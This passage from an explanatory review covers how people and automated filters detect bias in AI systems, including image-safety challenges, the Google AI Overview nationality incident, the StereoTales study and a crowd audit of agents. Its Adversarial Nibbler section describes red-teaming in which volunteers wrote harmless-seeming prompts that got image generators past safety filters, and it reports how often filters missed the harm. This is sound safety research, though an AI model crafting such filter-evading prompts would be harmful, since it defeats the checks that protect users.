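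The evidence on explanations is mixed. The professionals in the European experiment could see how many points the generic AI deducted from women for their gender, yet its recommendations still pushed them towards men. Wilson and colleagues cite other experiments in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but the benefit depended on the type of explanation and was greater for difficult tasks. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports similarly inconsistent benefits from training reviewers and from showing them the system's confidence.

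*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked AI-extracted information for factual errors. Both the information they received beforehand and the design of the display significantly affected their performance. Unfairness may be harder to catch than factual errors, since a reviewer often has no original document to check the AI's output against.

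Wilson and colleagues also tested the implicit association test, a common part of workplace bias training that measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. Participants who took it before choosing candidates appeared to choose those who went against racial stereotypes about 13 percentage points more often. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the size of the change is uncertain. Such a shift would also not prove that people had become better at recognising a biased recommendation.

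Jakob and colleagues argue that the right remedy depends on which part of the judgement has gone wrong. Reviewers who can't tell fair decisions from unfair ones could benefit from practice in recognising the evidence. Those who can tell them apart but flag too few unfair decisions, or only the familiar kind, may instead need accurate information about how common each kind of unfairness is.

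## Adversarial Nibbler: volunteers, safety filters and professional raters

In most of the experiments on noticing bias, researchers chose or simulated the biased material. In Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that opened in 2023, volunteers had to find it themselves, and professional raters then checked what they found. The two groups agreed closely about sexual images but hardly at all about bias.

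### How the challenge worked

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round of a search for written requests that seem harmless but lead image generators to produce harmful pictures. The organisers looked for these because developers try to block requests that openly ask for something harmful. The round ran from July to October 2023 and used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion.

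A volunteer typed a request and saw up to 12 pictures, without learning which model had made each one. They could revise the request as often as they liked. To submit a picture, they labelled the harm it showed: sexual content, violence, stereotypes or bias, hate or harassment, or something else. They also marked which identity groups it targeted.

Of the 214 people who tried the challenge, 88 submitted at least one picture. They made 1,518 submissions, but half of the 88 made three or fewer and one person made more than a third. Website statistics suggest that about 70% of participants were in North America or Europe and almost none in Africa. The organisers recruited mainly among academics, offering places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop. Many participants therefore probably knew more about AI than the typical lay auditor.

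Fourteen professional raters trained in safety policy checked the submissions, with five raters reviewing each one. Each rater first marked the picture as safe or unsafe, or said they were unsure. Those who chose unsafe or unsure then picked from the same list of harms that the volunteers used, while those who chose safe explained why someone else might object. Volunteers earned points for each rater who called the request safe and the picture unsafe.

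### What the filters missed

Quaye and colleagues also ran the pictures through seven image classifiers, each trained to detect particular harms. They counted a picture as unsafe if any classifier gave a probability of harm above 50%. For the human verdict, they counted a picture as safe if at least three of the five raters called it safe, and as unsafe otherwise.

| | Filters: safe | Filters: unsafe |
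|---|---|---|
| Raters: safe | 25.7% | 3.7% |
| Raters: unsafe | 9.9% | 60.6% |

Raters judged 70.5% of the pictures unsafe (60.6 + 9.9). The filters passed 9.9 / 70.5 of these, or about 14%, for a hit rate of 86%. Their false alarm rate was 3.7 / 29.4, or about 13%.

These figures don't show how often a filter misses bias in ordinary use, because they cover every kind of harm, more than half of the submissions were sexual, and volunteers submitted only pictures they considered failures. Quaye and colleagues looked separately at pictures that at least two raters had given the same harm label. Among those with an overall human verdict of unsafe, the filters caught 99.5% of the sexual pictures, 59% of the violent ones and 4 of the 17 biased ones. Seventeen pictures are too few for a reliable rate, but the filters' good average across all harms was clearly due to sexual content.

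The table also scores the filters against the raters' judgments. Raters and filters both passed 25.7% of the pictures, or about 390, although a volunteer had reported each of these as harmful. If the volunteer was right about a picture, the raters and the filters were both wrong, but the table counts the filters as correct.

Filters for the written requests did much worse. Raters considered 47.6% of the requests unsafe, and the filters passed about two-thirds of those. Quaye and colleagues conclude that people pick up on context that filters miss. But raters judged each request after judging its picture, so a harmful picture may have led them to rate a harmless request as unsafe.

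### Why volunteers and raters disagreed about bias

The next table shows how many pictures received each harm label. A picture could have more than one.

| Harm | Volunteers | At least one rater | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Stereotypes or bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Violence | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Hate or harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |
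| Other | 94 | 278 | 98 | 38 |

Volunteers labelled 407 pictures as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters used that label on only three. At least one rater used it on 150 pictures in all, so at least 257 of the volunteers' 407 received no such label from any rater.

The raters hardly agreed with each other about bias either. They used the bias label about 175 times in some 7,600 ratings. If they had assigned those labels at random, about eight pictures would have received two or more. In fact 22 did, so the raters agreed somewhat more than chance would produce. Still, of the 150 pictures that received the label at all, 128 received it from only one of the five raters. A majority vote would have discarded nearly all of these reports, as the practitioners interviewed by Deng and colleagues had feared.

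Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because raters spent about five minutes on each submission and correctly judged 92% of the pictures with known answers that the organisers mixed in. But this check can't reveal a blind spot that the organisers share with the raters.

The volunteers may have reported too many harms, because the organisers gave a small bonus to those who reported the widest variety. But most of the points depended on raters agreeing that a picture was unsafe, so a volunteer gained little from a weak claim.

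Quaye and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people's backgrounds and experiences shape what they recognise as a stereotype. They think the raters were probably less diverse than the volunteers, but they didn't collect the volunteers' personal details. At least one rater marked race or ethnicity as "targeted" in 732 pictures, while volunteers marked it in 211. For body type, the counts were 1,450 and 86. The raters seem to have marked any trait they could see, while the volunteers marked the group they thought the picture harmed. If the two groups understood the question about who was targeted differently, they may also have disagreed about what "stereotypes and bias" covers.

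The rating task may also have hidden the bias. Volunteers saw up to 12 pictures at once, but raters saw only one. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later challenge that used the same interface. To explain "stereotypes and bias" to participants, the organisers showed them the results of a request for a model on a catwalk, and every picture was of a white woman. A rater who saw just one of these pictures would have had no reason to object, and would not have reached the list of harms after marking it safe. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover harm in individual pictures but not in how often different groups appear. They do not report showing any raters all 12 pictures, which would have tested this explanation.

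Fixed labels can also lose information. *Just a strange pic*, a 2025 study of image safety ratings, examined what raters wrote in their own words. Many described distress, unease or possible trauma that the labels didn't cover. But some were reacting to distorted faces and other drawing errors, so a wider choice of labels would not necessarily have uncovered more bias.

### DIVE: a broader crowd judges the disputed pictures

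In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) showed 1,000 pictures from an expanded version of the challenge's data to a much larger group of lay people. They named the resulting dataset DIVE, for Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation. They recruited raters from the United States and Britain, with 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnic groups. After they removed unreliable raters, 637 remained.

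Each participant rated about 50 pictures, and each picture received about 32 ratings. Participants saw the request and one picture. They scored how harmful they found the picture and how harmful they thought others would find it, from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"). They then chose reasons and could add comments.

The researchers deliberately selected disputed pictures, 450 of them about bias, 300 sexual and 250 violent. The volunteer and all five trained raters had called 44% of the pictures in the full collection unsafe, but only 5.5% of those in the DIVE set. Another 37% of the DIVE set were pictures that only the volunteer had called unsafe. DIVE therefore can't be used to estimate how often trained raters miss harm in general, but it is well suited to testing whether anyone else shares the volunteers' objections.

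#### Differences between groups

If one Black and one White participant scored the same kind of picture, the Black participant would give the higher score about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Women would score higher than men 55% of the time. The largest figure for any two age groups was 50.3%, a difference that was statistically significant because there were so many ratings but is too small to matter much. When participants estimated the harm to others, the figures fell to 53% for Black and White participants and 52% for women and men.

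People within a group disagreed widely. Agreement across all participants was 0.24, where chance would give 0. Black participants aged 18 to 27 were the most distinctive group, with agreement of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else, a ratio of 1.38. Even 0.33 is low, so a company that added one young Black rater to a panel could not assume that this person's ratings represented the group's.

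To see how these differences could affect a real safety check, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then averaged each panel's scores. Of the 450 bias pictures, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the comparison panel usually passed. White panels usually passed 17 that the comparison panel flagged. A panel's makeup therefore changed the verdict on about one in 20 disputed bias pictures.

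#### Differences from the trained raters

The gap between the lay participants and the trained raters was larger. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same ratings, found that 25% of the pictures were considered safe by most trained raters but unsafe by the lay participants. The two groups disagreed most about bias.

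The lay participants were not competing on a leaderboard and had not made the pictures, so their ratings support at least some of the volunteers' reports. They also saw one picture at a time, so a pattern visible only across 12 pictures can't explain all of the original disagreement. But their ratings don't support every report. On average, they rated the harm to themselves at about 1 out of 4, and "not harmful" was the most common answer when they gave reasons.

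Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Trained raters had to rate each picture as safe, unsafe or unsure under a policy, while lay participants could record mild harm. The researchers also took the higher of each participant's two scores before finding the most common score for the picture. A picture could therefore count as harmful because participants thought other people would object, even if few of them minded it themselves.

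It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from experience. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they couldn't separate the effects of background and training. They also found that, on bias, Black participants' ratings matched the trained raters' more closely than other groups' ratings did. This counts against a simple version of the explanation that Quaye and colleagues favour, because the opposite would be more likely if the trained raters had mainly lacked the experience of Black people. Together with the modest differences between ethnic groups, this finding suggests that the instructions and the rating scale mattered at least as much as the raters' backgrounds, although no experiment has varied these factors separately.

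The comments show that people sometimes recognise stereotypes about groups they don't belong to. The 2024 report compared comments by Black, East Asian and White women, and the White women mentioned the widest range of stereotypes. One objected that a picture showed Argentinians living "a stereotypically poor life". Kingsley and colleagues hoped for this when they proposed recruiting allies as auditors. But the DIVE researchers warn that people who judge on behalf of others may overestimate the harm.

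### Newer filters and image judges

More recent filters have the same weakness on bias. The DIVE researchers tested two, LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2. LlavaGuard flagged 34% of the 1,000 pictures and ShieldGemma 2 flagged 25%, close to the trained raters' 24%. Measured against the lay participants' ratings, both filters and the trained raters had high miss rates for bias. All three passed the same 307 of the 450 bias pictures (68%), compared with 38% of the sexual pictures and 35% of the violent ones. Combining a filter with trained raters would therefore have helped less with bias than with other harms.

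The choice of filter makes a large difference to general safety checks. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with two people's agreed verdicts on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter matched 59.0% of the verdicts, the Unsafe Diffusion filter 73.5%, and the Moderation API 89.2%. But the people marked each picture only as safe or unsafe, so even the best score is little evidence of how well a filter detects stereotypes.

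The PLACES challenge was a much larger test. More than 500 students in Ghana, Nigeria and India submitted 26,139 pictures, and stereotypes and bias was the most common label. The safety filter ShieldGemma 2 passed 50% of the pictures with that label. That figure is a poor estimate of how much bias the filter detects, because it checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, and it flagged pictures labelled as biased under one of those headings. The filter also passed 85% of the pictures that students had labelled as sexual, a harm it is supposed to detect. Either it performed badly or the students used the label more broadly than the filter's developers did.

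Many of the students' reports depended on local knowledge. One student reported that the Hindu goddess Saraswati appeared with a guitar instead of her traditional veena. Another noted that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only images of North Indian ceremonies. University staff checked the submissions and encouraged students to draw on their own surroundings, so the results partly reflect that coaching. Rastogi and colleagues didn't ask trained raters from elsewhere to judge the same pictures, so the study doesn't show how many of these problems outsiders miss. The work was also hard on the participants. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

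Automated judges do better when told which stereotype to look for, just as LLM judges can score text for known stereotypes. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,831 scenes from two published collections of stereotypes. For each scene, they wrote one request that left a trait such as race or gender open and two that specified it. They generated three pictures per request with Qwen-Image to measure tendencies that no single picture would show.

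In a check on 100 scenes, 12 people and two automated judges scored how stereotypical each picture was. The people's scores correlated with the judges' at 0.76 and 0.78, and with each other at 0.65. In a further test, judges identified which of two traits each picture showed. When the request left the trait open, one judge found the stereotype in 52.5% of pictures and the opposite in 5.4%, while a second found them in 37.0% and 3.5%. Both judges therefore found the stereotype about ten times as often as its opposite. These rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because Dai and colleagues had kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. The open requests also produced stereotypical pictures on three other generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, with average scores above 3 out of 5 for all three.

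The judges did poorly with traits that are hard to see. For social class, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, they answered "neither" for more than 70% of the pictures, so a low stereotype rate for these traits doesn't show that a generator is fair. The method also tests only stereotypes that someone has already written down. A judge could count how often Indian brides appear in North Indian ceremonies, but only after someone like the student in the PLACES challenge had pointed out the problem.

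Instructing a model to answer as a member of a group has not replaced that group's judgement. The DIVE researchers asked a small version of Google's Gemma model to rate the pictures, with and without a description of the group it should represent. The correlation between its ratings and the group's was 0.02 without the description and about 0.23 with it. The description may not be the cause of this improvement, because the prompts that included it also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, while the other prompt did not.

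## StereoTales: people and language models judge the same stereotypes

On 23 August 2026 the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two Google searches in French, "I am alone with an Italian" and "I am alone with an Algerian". Google often places an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above its search results. According to *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026), the summary for the Italian recommended enjoying Italian charm while trusting your intuition if you felt unsafe. The summary for the Algerian gave the numbers for phoning the police and texting for help by its second sentence.

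Saliou repeated and extended the experiment for Next, a French technology news site, on the chatbots Google Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. To varying degrees, all three responded more favourably to Western nationalities than to several African ones, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. According to *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026), only Gemini reacted to the bare statement. Next had to rephrase it as a question to get comparable answers from the other two.

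A Reddit user had found the problem in English before the comedian made it famous in France. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed that user's report on 20 August. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the summary included advice to lock the door and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, reproduced a similar answer about Muslims but not about Christians or Hindus, though other users reported harmful answers about other religions. Mitra, who researches search engines, thinks the answers vary with the place, the time and the user, and that Google may also pick at random among several answers.

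This variation makes a single pair of searches weak evidence. Suppose half of all such searches produced a police warning, whatever the nationality. Someone who searched once for each of two nationalities would still see the warning for the Algerian alone a quarter of the time, and would be likely to post that result. Luck is an unlikely explanation here, because several people and newsrooms found similar patterns, including Imperatrice (2026), who tried several models and origins in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*. But there were exceptions, and Hajdari mentions one in which a search about a Haitian produced a reminder that nationality makes no difference.

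Google replied on X on 20 August, three days before the comedian's video, that the results "are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It also said that the answers depended on the exact search and that the problem was not specific to one group. According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), the company blamed the word "alone". That may explain why even the summary about the Italian mentioned safety, but it can't explain why the Algerian's summary was so much more alarming, since both searches contained the word.

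Hajdari reports that by 26 August the same searches were producing neutral answers or requests for more context. The change may not have reached every language. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) ("Relax with a Belarusian, look for the police with an Avar") reported that Russian users were still getting different advice depending on nationality. Avars are an ethnic group from Russia's North Caucasus. Life.ru is a tabloid with state funding, and nobody else appears to have confirmed its report.

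Three months before the video, automated research had found harmful stereotypes in models from Google and its competitors. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connected the Google case with StereoTales, a study the AI security company Giskard had published in May. StereoTales also asked people and language models to judge the same stereotypes, so it can show where their judgements differ.

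### How software found the stereotypes

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write short stories about a character with one specified trait, then looked at which other traits the models added. For example, a prompt might describe a character with a high income who is going to a job interview, without specifying age, gender or religion.

The researchers chose 36 scenarios and 79 traits, grouped under 19 attributes such as age, religion and income level. Combining every trait with every scenario gave 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the traits, scenarios and prompt template into the study's ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian. Each of 23 models then wrote one story of about 200 words for each prompt in each language, for a total of about 650,000 stories.

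Three other language models read each story and recorded the character's traits from a fixed list. People checked this step in English and French and found that the models seldom invented traits. Nobody checked the other eight languages, where the extraction may be less accurate.

The researchers then searched for pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often. They measured this with lift, which divides how common a trait is among characters with the specified trait by how common it is overall:

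Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Suppose the income attribute has three levels. One model writes 360 stories for each level (36 scenarios in ten languages), or 1,080 in all. If 40 of the characters are Jewish, the overall rate is 40/1,080, or 3.7%. If 30 of those 40 have high incomes, the rate among high-income characters is 30/360, or 8.3%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a lift of 2.25, so the model makes high-income characters Jewish more than twice as often as its characters in general.

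StereoTales kept a pair only if its lift was at least 2 and the excess was statistically significant. Lift alone is unreliable in small samples. With the same proportions in a single language, 3 of the 36 high-income characters and 4 of all 108 characters would be Jewish. The lift would still be 2.25, but chance alone would put at least three of those four in the high-income group about 11% of the time. StereoTales also made the significance test stricter to account for the large number of pairs it checked.

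They ran the analysis once on all the languages together, which gave 784 pairs, and once on each language separately, which gave 1,469. Many pairs appeared in both lists, leaving 1,580 different associations.

This method can find stereotypes that nobody has written down, which a fixed set of questions such as BBQ can't do. But it can miss bias involving traits that are common overall, because a trait's lift can never exceed 1 divided by its overall rate. If 60% of all characters were European, for example, the highest possible lift would be 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, and no pair linking another trait to being European could pass the threshold. A model could even make nearly every character European without the test flagging it.

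StereoTales would probably also have missed the problem with Google's summaries. It records traits such as religion, occupation and income, so its data would not show that a story portrayed an immigrant as dangerous. An automated test could easily have swapped nationalities in "I'm alone with a…", as hiring tests swap names, but someone would first have had to think of that sentence, as the Reddit user and the comedian did.

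### What the models wrote

Some of the 1,580 associations were harmless or even sensible, such as the link between being old and being retired. The researchers counted an association as harmful if a human panel gave it a median rating of at least 4 on a five-point scale.

By this standard, every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model also produced about 200 other associations. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries. Twelve linked Jewish characters with jobs in finance, and ten linked high incomes with being Jewish. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models.

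More capable models did no better; if anything, those that ranked higher on a public leaderboard produced slightly more harmful associations. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models they tested, scores 99.7% on BBQ. A model can therefore answer nearly every question about stereotypes correctly and still write stories that contain them. The models produced fewer harmful associations when the prompt forbade stereotypical portrayals, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

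The stereotypes also depended on the language. About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray immigrants from Latin America as less educated. They linked living in the countryside with being illiterate almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Other associations, such as the one between women and administrative support jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

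In most comparisons with a clear result, harmful associations about a group were more common in languages where that group is a protected minority among the speakers. The Russian report about Avars fits this pattern, although StereoTales didn't include Russian. A company that tests only in English could miss many stereotypes its users see in other languages.

### The same questions for people and models

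For the human ratings, the researchers recruited 247 people in Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person judged 50 associations. They rated their agreement that each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and said whether they thought the pattern was common in real life. About eight people rated each association.

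Like a majority vote, the median can hide a minority's objection. If three of eight raters gave an association a 5 and the other five gave it a 3, it would not count as harmful. The researchers chose this strict rule to avoid overstating the problem, so their totals are probably too low.

The 23 models that wrote the stories then answered the same two questions. Each model rated every association three times, with the questions in random order each time.

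The researchers averaged the people's ratings and the models' ratings separately for each association. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order from least to most harmful and 0 would mean no relationship. The models therefore rated as harmful many of the stereotypes that people found harmful, including ones the models had produced themselves.

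Overall, the models rated harm about 0.11 points lower than people did and gave the top rating of 5 about a third as often. Their ratings were lower for associations involving age, religion, immigration status, education, income, employment, marital status, political views, and whether someone lived in a town or the countryside, with average gaps of 0.13 to 0.31 points depending on the attribute. For gender, the models' ratings were 0.12 points higher than people's.

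Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models are most cautious about gender because fairness research and safety training have concentrated on it. The pattern fits this explanation, but the study didn't examine how companies trained the models. Many public discussions of prejudice give less attention to social class and age than to gender, so the models may have learned the difference from ordinary text.

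The researchers call the lower ratings a "blind spot", which may be too strong. The gaps are small on a five-point scale, and part of each gap exists because the models give lower ratings in general. The averages also cover all 1,580 associations, most of which the panel did not consider harmful. If people rated the link between old age and retirement 1.8 on average and models rated it 1.3, the gap for age would widen, although the models would have missed nothing harmful. Comparing only the associations that people rated 4 or higher would better test what LLM judges miss.

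Education, employment and income were among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the models' stories, and also among those where the models underrated harm the most. A developer who asks a model to check its own stories for stereotypes would therefore get the least help with these attributes.

### Why adding more LLM judges doesn't help

Developers often combine several LLM judges, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. This works when the mistakes are independent. If one judge rates a stereotype too low and another rates it too high, their average will be closer to the right rating.

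But the judges in StereoTales tended to make the same mistakes. Some were harsher overall, with most of OpenAI's models giving higher ratings than Google's. Once the researchers adjusted for this, models from American, European and Chinese companies showed a similar pattern across attributes. Relative to their other ratings, they all tended to rate stereotypes about income or religion lower than the British panel did.

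Suppose people give a religious stereotype an average rating of 4, and a developer blocks anything that the judges rate 4 or higher. The judges share a tendency to rate religious stereotypes 0.3 points too low, so each judge's ratings vary at random around 3.7, independently of the other judges, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Number of judges | Chance that their average rating reaches 4 |
|---|---|
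| 1 | 31% |
| 9 | 7% |
| 36 | 0.1% |

With more judges, the random errors cancel out and the average gets closer to 3.7. A single judge would sometimes catch the stereotype by luck, but 36 judges almost never would. They would also agree closely, which the developer might mistake for a sign that they were right. In StereoTales, the models disagreed with each other less than people did.

The developer could correct the error by lowering the threshold for religious stereotypes to 3.7. But the developer would need ratings from people to know that the error was 0.3 points, and would need to check again whenever the judges changed. People could rate just a sample of outputs for each attribute, with extra examples of the groups that LLM judges tend to get wrong.

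### One panel in one country

All the human raters lived in Britain and rated the associations in English, and 89.9% of the raters were white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country because they expected raters from countries with opposing views of a stereotype to give conflicting answers, which would average out to an unclear result.

That choice gave them a consistent standard for comparing models, but it removed disagreements that a company with users around the world would want to know about. British raters may also miss a stereotype that people in India or Brazil would recognise immediately. An association that appeared only in Hindi could count as harmless because nobody on the panel understood it. The researchers therefore describe their counts as minimums, especially for languages other than English.

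The panel's ratings aren't a moral ground truth either. Models rated religious stereotypes as less harmful than these 247 people did, but the study can't show which of them was right. A different panel could change the list of attributes on which models seem too lenient. For example, if a panel of older people rated stereotypes about age as more harmful than the British panel did, the gap between the models and the panel on age would widen. The researchers have published the associations and the rating software, so others can repeat the ratings with different people without generating the stories again.

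The task was also easier than noticing bias in everyday use. Software had already counted how often traits appeared together in the stories, so participants only had to judge the harm in a pair of traits, such as being Jewish and working in finance. They knew the question was about harmful stereotypes. They didn't read the stories, where a single Jewish banker would have given them no reason to object.

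### How good average agreement can hide errors

Other recent studies report better results for LLM judges. The judge that Kumar and colleagues used agreed well with human raters about stereotypes. In Dai and colleagues' picture ratings, the two automated judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.76 and 0.78, higher than the 0.65 correlation between people's own scores.

This kind of comparison can make a judge look better than it is. Averaging many people's scores removes much of the individual variation, so anyone's scores will match the average better than they match another person's. If two people's scores typically correlate at 0.65, one person's scores should correlate with the average of a large group at about √0.65, or 0.81. A judge that reaches 0.77 against that average does slightly worse than a typical person, even though 0.77 is higher than 0.65. A fair comparison would test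 the judge and each person against the same average, leaving out that person's own scores.

Even a fair comparison can hide serious errors about a particular group, because that group may make up only a small part of the test. Suppose people and an LLM judge both review 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are about religion. People find stereotypes in 40 of those 100, but the judge finds none.

| Subject | Outputs | Judge agrees with people | Agreement |
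|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everything else | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 915 | 91.5% |

The judge's overall agreement with people is 91.5%, but its hit rate for religious stereotypes is 0%. Its 60% agreement on religion is also misleading, because all of it comes from outputs that both the judge and people passed. Anyone who relies on a judge should therefore check its hit rate and false alarm rate for each group. Measuring these rates takes more human ratings than measuring overall agreement, because a random sample may contain very few biased outputs about a small group.

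Correlations have the same weakness as Perspective API's bias test, which checked the order of the scores but not their level. A model that rated every religious stereotype 0.3 points lower than people did would still correlate perfectly with their ratings on that subject.

Besides judging finished outputs, people in a bias audit have to decide which stereotypes to look for, and members of a community often know about ones that outsiders don't. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, tested whether a language model could take over some of this work. They surveyed Jewish people about antisemitism and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to help turn the open-ended answers into a bias benchmark. The model did poorly, and the researchers considered the quality problems in its output unacceptable. They concluded that it was no substitute for human annotators and that using it cancelled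 out many of the benefits of asking the community.

A current model would probably make far fewer mistakes in a task like this. But more than half of the models in StereoTales linked Jewish characters with finance, and religion was one of the attributes on which models rated harm lower than people did. A model helping to write a benchmark on antisemitism might therefore leave out some of the survey's examples as too mild. Jewish reviewers could catch such omissions by comparing the finished benchmark with the original answers.

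## The 2026 crowd audit of everyday decisions by AI agents

In StereoTales, software found stereotypes in stories and people rated how harmful each one was. Alexander, Li and colleagues divided the work similarly for *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), but they had people decide which of several hundred cases should be investigated first. The cases concern AI agents, programs that use a language model to make choices and carry out tasks, such as booking an appointment. The audit covered ordinary life, from ordering lunch to watching a fishing tournament, whereas earlier audits of such choices mostly covered hiring and criminal justice.

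### How the search worked

The method comes from *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025). A language model invents characters who belong to a given group, then plays each character and chooses between two actions. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o play 100 characters per group in four situations, and the groups' choices differed significantly in 11 of 12 tests. When a safety organisation advised people not to join a protest, 99 of the 100 Asian characters stayed away, while every Black and Native American character joined. When the researchers instead told GPT-4o what someone had chosen and asked which group that person most likely belonged to, it showed significant bias in only one of 12 tests.

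To cover more situations, Alexander and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey, which sorts Americans' daily activities into 465 types. They removed vague or unsuitable types and paired 268 of the rest with each of race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable actions. In one scenario, someone with a spreading rash can either book a same-day appointment through an app or phone a smaller clinic nearby.

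GPT-5.4 then wrote and played 20 characters for each group. In the rash scenario, 18 of the 20 Asian characters used the app, but none of the Pacific Islander or Native American characters did. The demographic parity difference was therefore 0.90 − 0 = 0.90.

The software tried each scenario on about a third of the characters and dropped it if the difference was below 0.12. It ran the remaining scenarios on all the characters and kept those with a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). When a scenario failed, GPT-5.4 received the overall result and wrote a new scenario for the same activity, up to three times.

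The text of a scenario was not supposed to hint at the group under test. For example, the researchers rejected a race scenario that contrasted "exploring international foods" with "browsing local products" because it could link race with foreignness. To catch such hints, two researchers read each scenario without knowing whether it concerned race, gender or politics, and discussed it if both guessed correctly. They reviewed 40 scenarios for hints and removed 26, then removed three more that made little sense, which left 506. Two people guessing at random would both have been right about one time in nine, or for about 60 scenarios, so most of the texts do not seem to have revealed what was being tested.

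### Why 506 cases don't show how common the bias is

The search was designed to find differences. GPT-5.4 was instructed to choose a dilemma that a model might treat differently depending on the group, and it tried again when it failed. The resulting 63% (506 of 804) is therefore not an estimate of how often AI agents are biased in everyday decisions.

The researchers also didn't adjust the significance test for repeated attempts. With three attempts, a pairing with no real difference has up to a 14% chance of passing (1 − 0.95³). If none of the 804 pairings had a real difference, about 115 could still have passed by luck. So luck probably explains some of the 506 cases, but it can't explain most of them.

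GPT-5.4 wrote each character from instructions that included the character's group and a question about the coming decision, such as whether this person would prioritize an available appointment over a familiar point of contact. Much of the stereotype may therefore enter when the model describes the character, before the character makes a choice. Li and colleagues found that this step made a large difference. In their flood scenario, GPT-4o's choices showed no significant bias by race or gender when the descriptions were not written with the decision in mind.

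The atlas is therefore good evidence of what GPT-5.4 assumes about groups when it has to imagine their members, but weaker evidence of how an agent would treat a real customer, because the agent might not know the customer's group and might learn the customer's habits from experience.

### What the characters did

Some assumptions recurred across unrelated scenarios. In 20 cases that offered a formal and an informal way to deal with someone, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. Only a quarter of the very conservative characters completed a census form online, while all the other characters did. Non-binary characters repeatedly chose the more private option, such as waiting for an enclosed window at a government office instead of using an open desk.

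A single such choice may do little harm, but several could add up. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. The agent might phone a clinic instead of booking online and text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate. The user would then have fewer records to support a complaint or refund claim.

In 48.6% of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice despite their different names and backgrounds, which real groups seldom do.

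The researchers repeated 306 of the cases with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The groups' choices followed a broadly similar order in 92.8% and 94.1% of cases, respectively, but both models used the characters that GPT-5.4 had written. If a description portrayed a non-binary character as private, any competent model would tend to act accordingly. The models agreed in only about 53% of cases on which two groups were furthest apart.

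### Turning pairs of choices into a ranking

The crowd audit used the same 306 cases, divided equally among race, gender and politics. The researchers paid 500 adults in the United States $3 each to compare pairs of cases and choose which one deserved priority in a review of AI bias. The participants made 8,010 choices. Each case came with a description of the largest difference between groups and a reminder that it was statistically significant, so participants didn't have to notice any bias themselves, which individuals often fail to do.

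The 306 cases form 46,665 possible pairs, so most pairs never appeared. The researchers filled the gaps with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, it gives each item a positive strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If case A has a strength of 3 and case B has 1, people should choose A in 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of comparisons. If C has a strength of 0.5, they should choose B over C 67% of the time and A over C 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. A computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the strength, so that an average case scores about zero.

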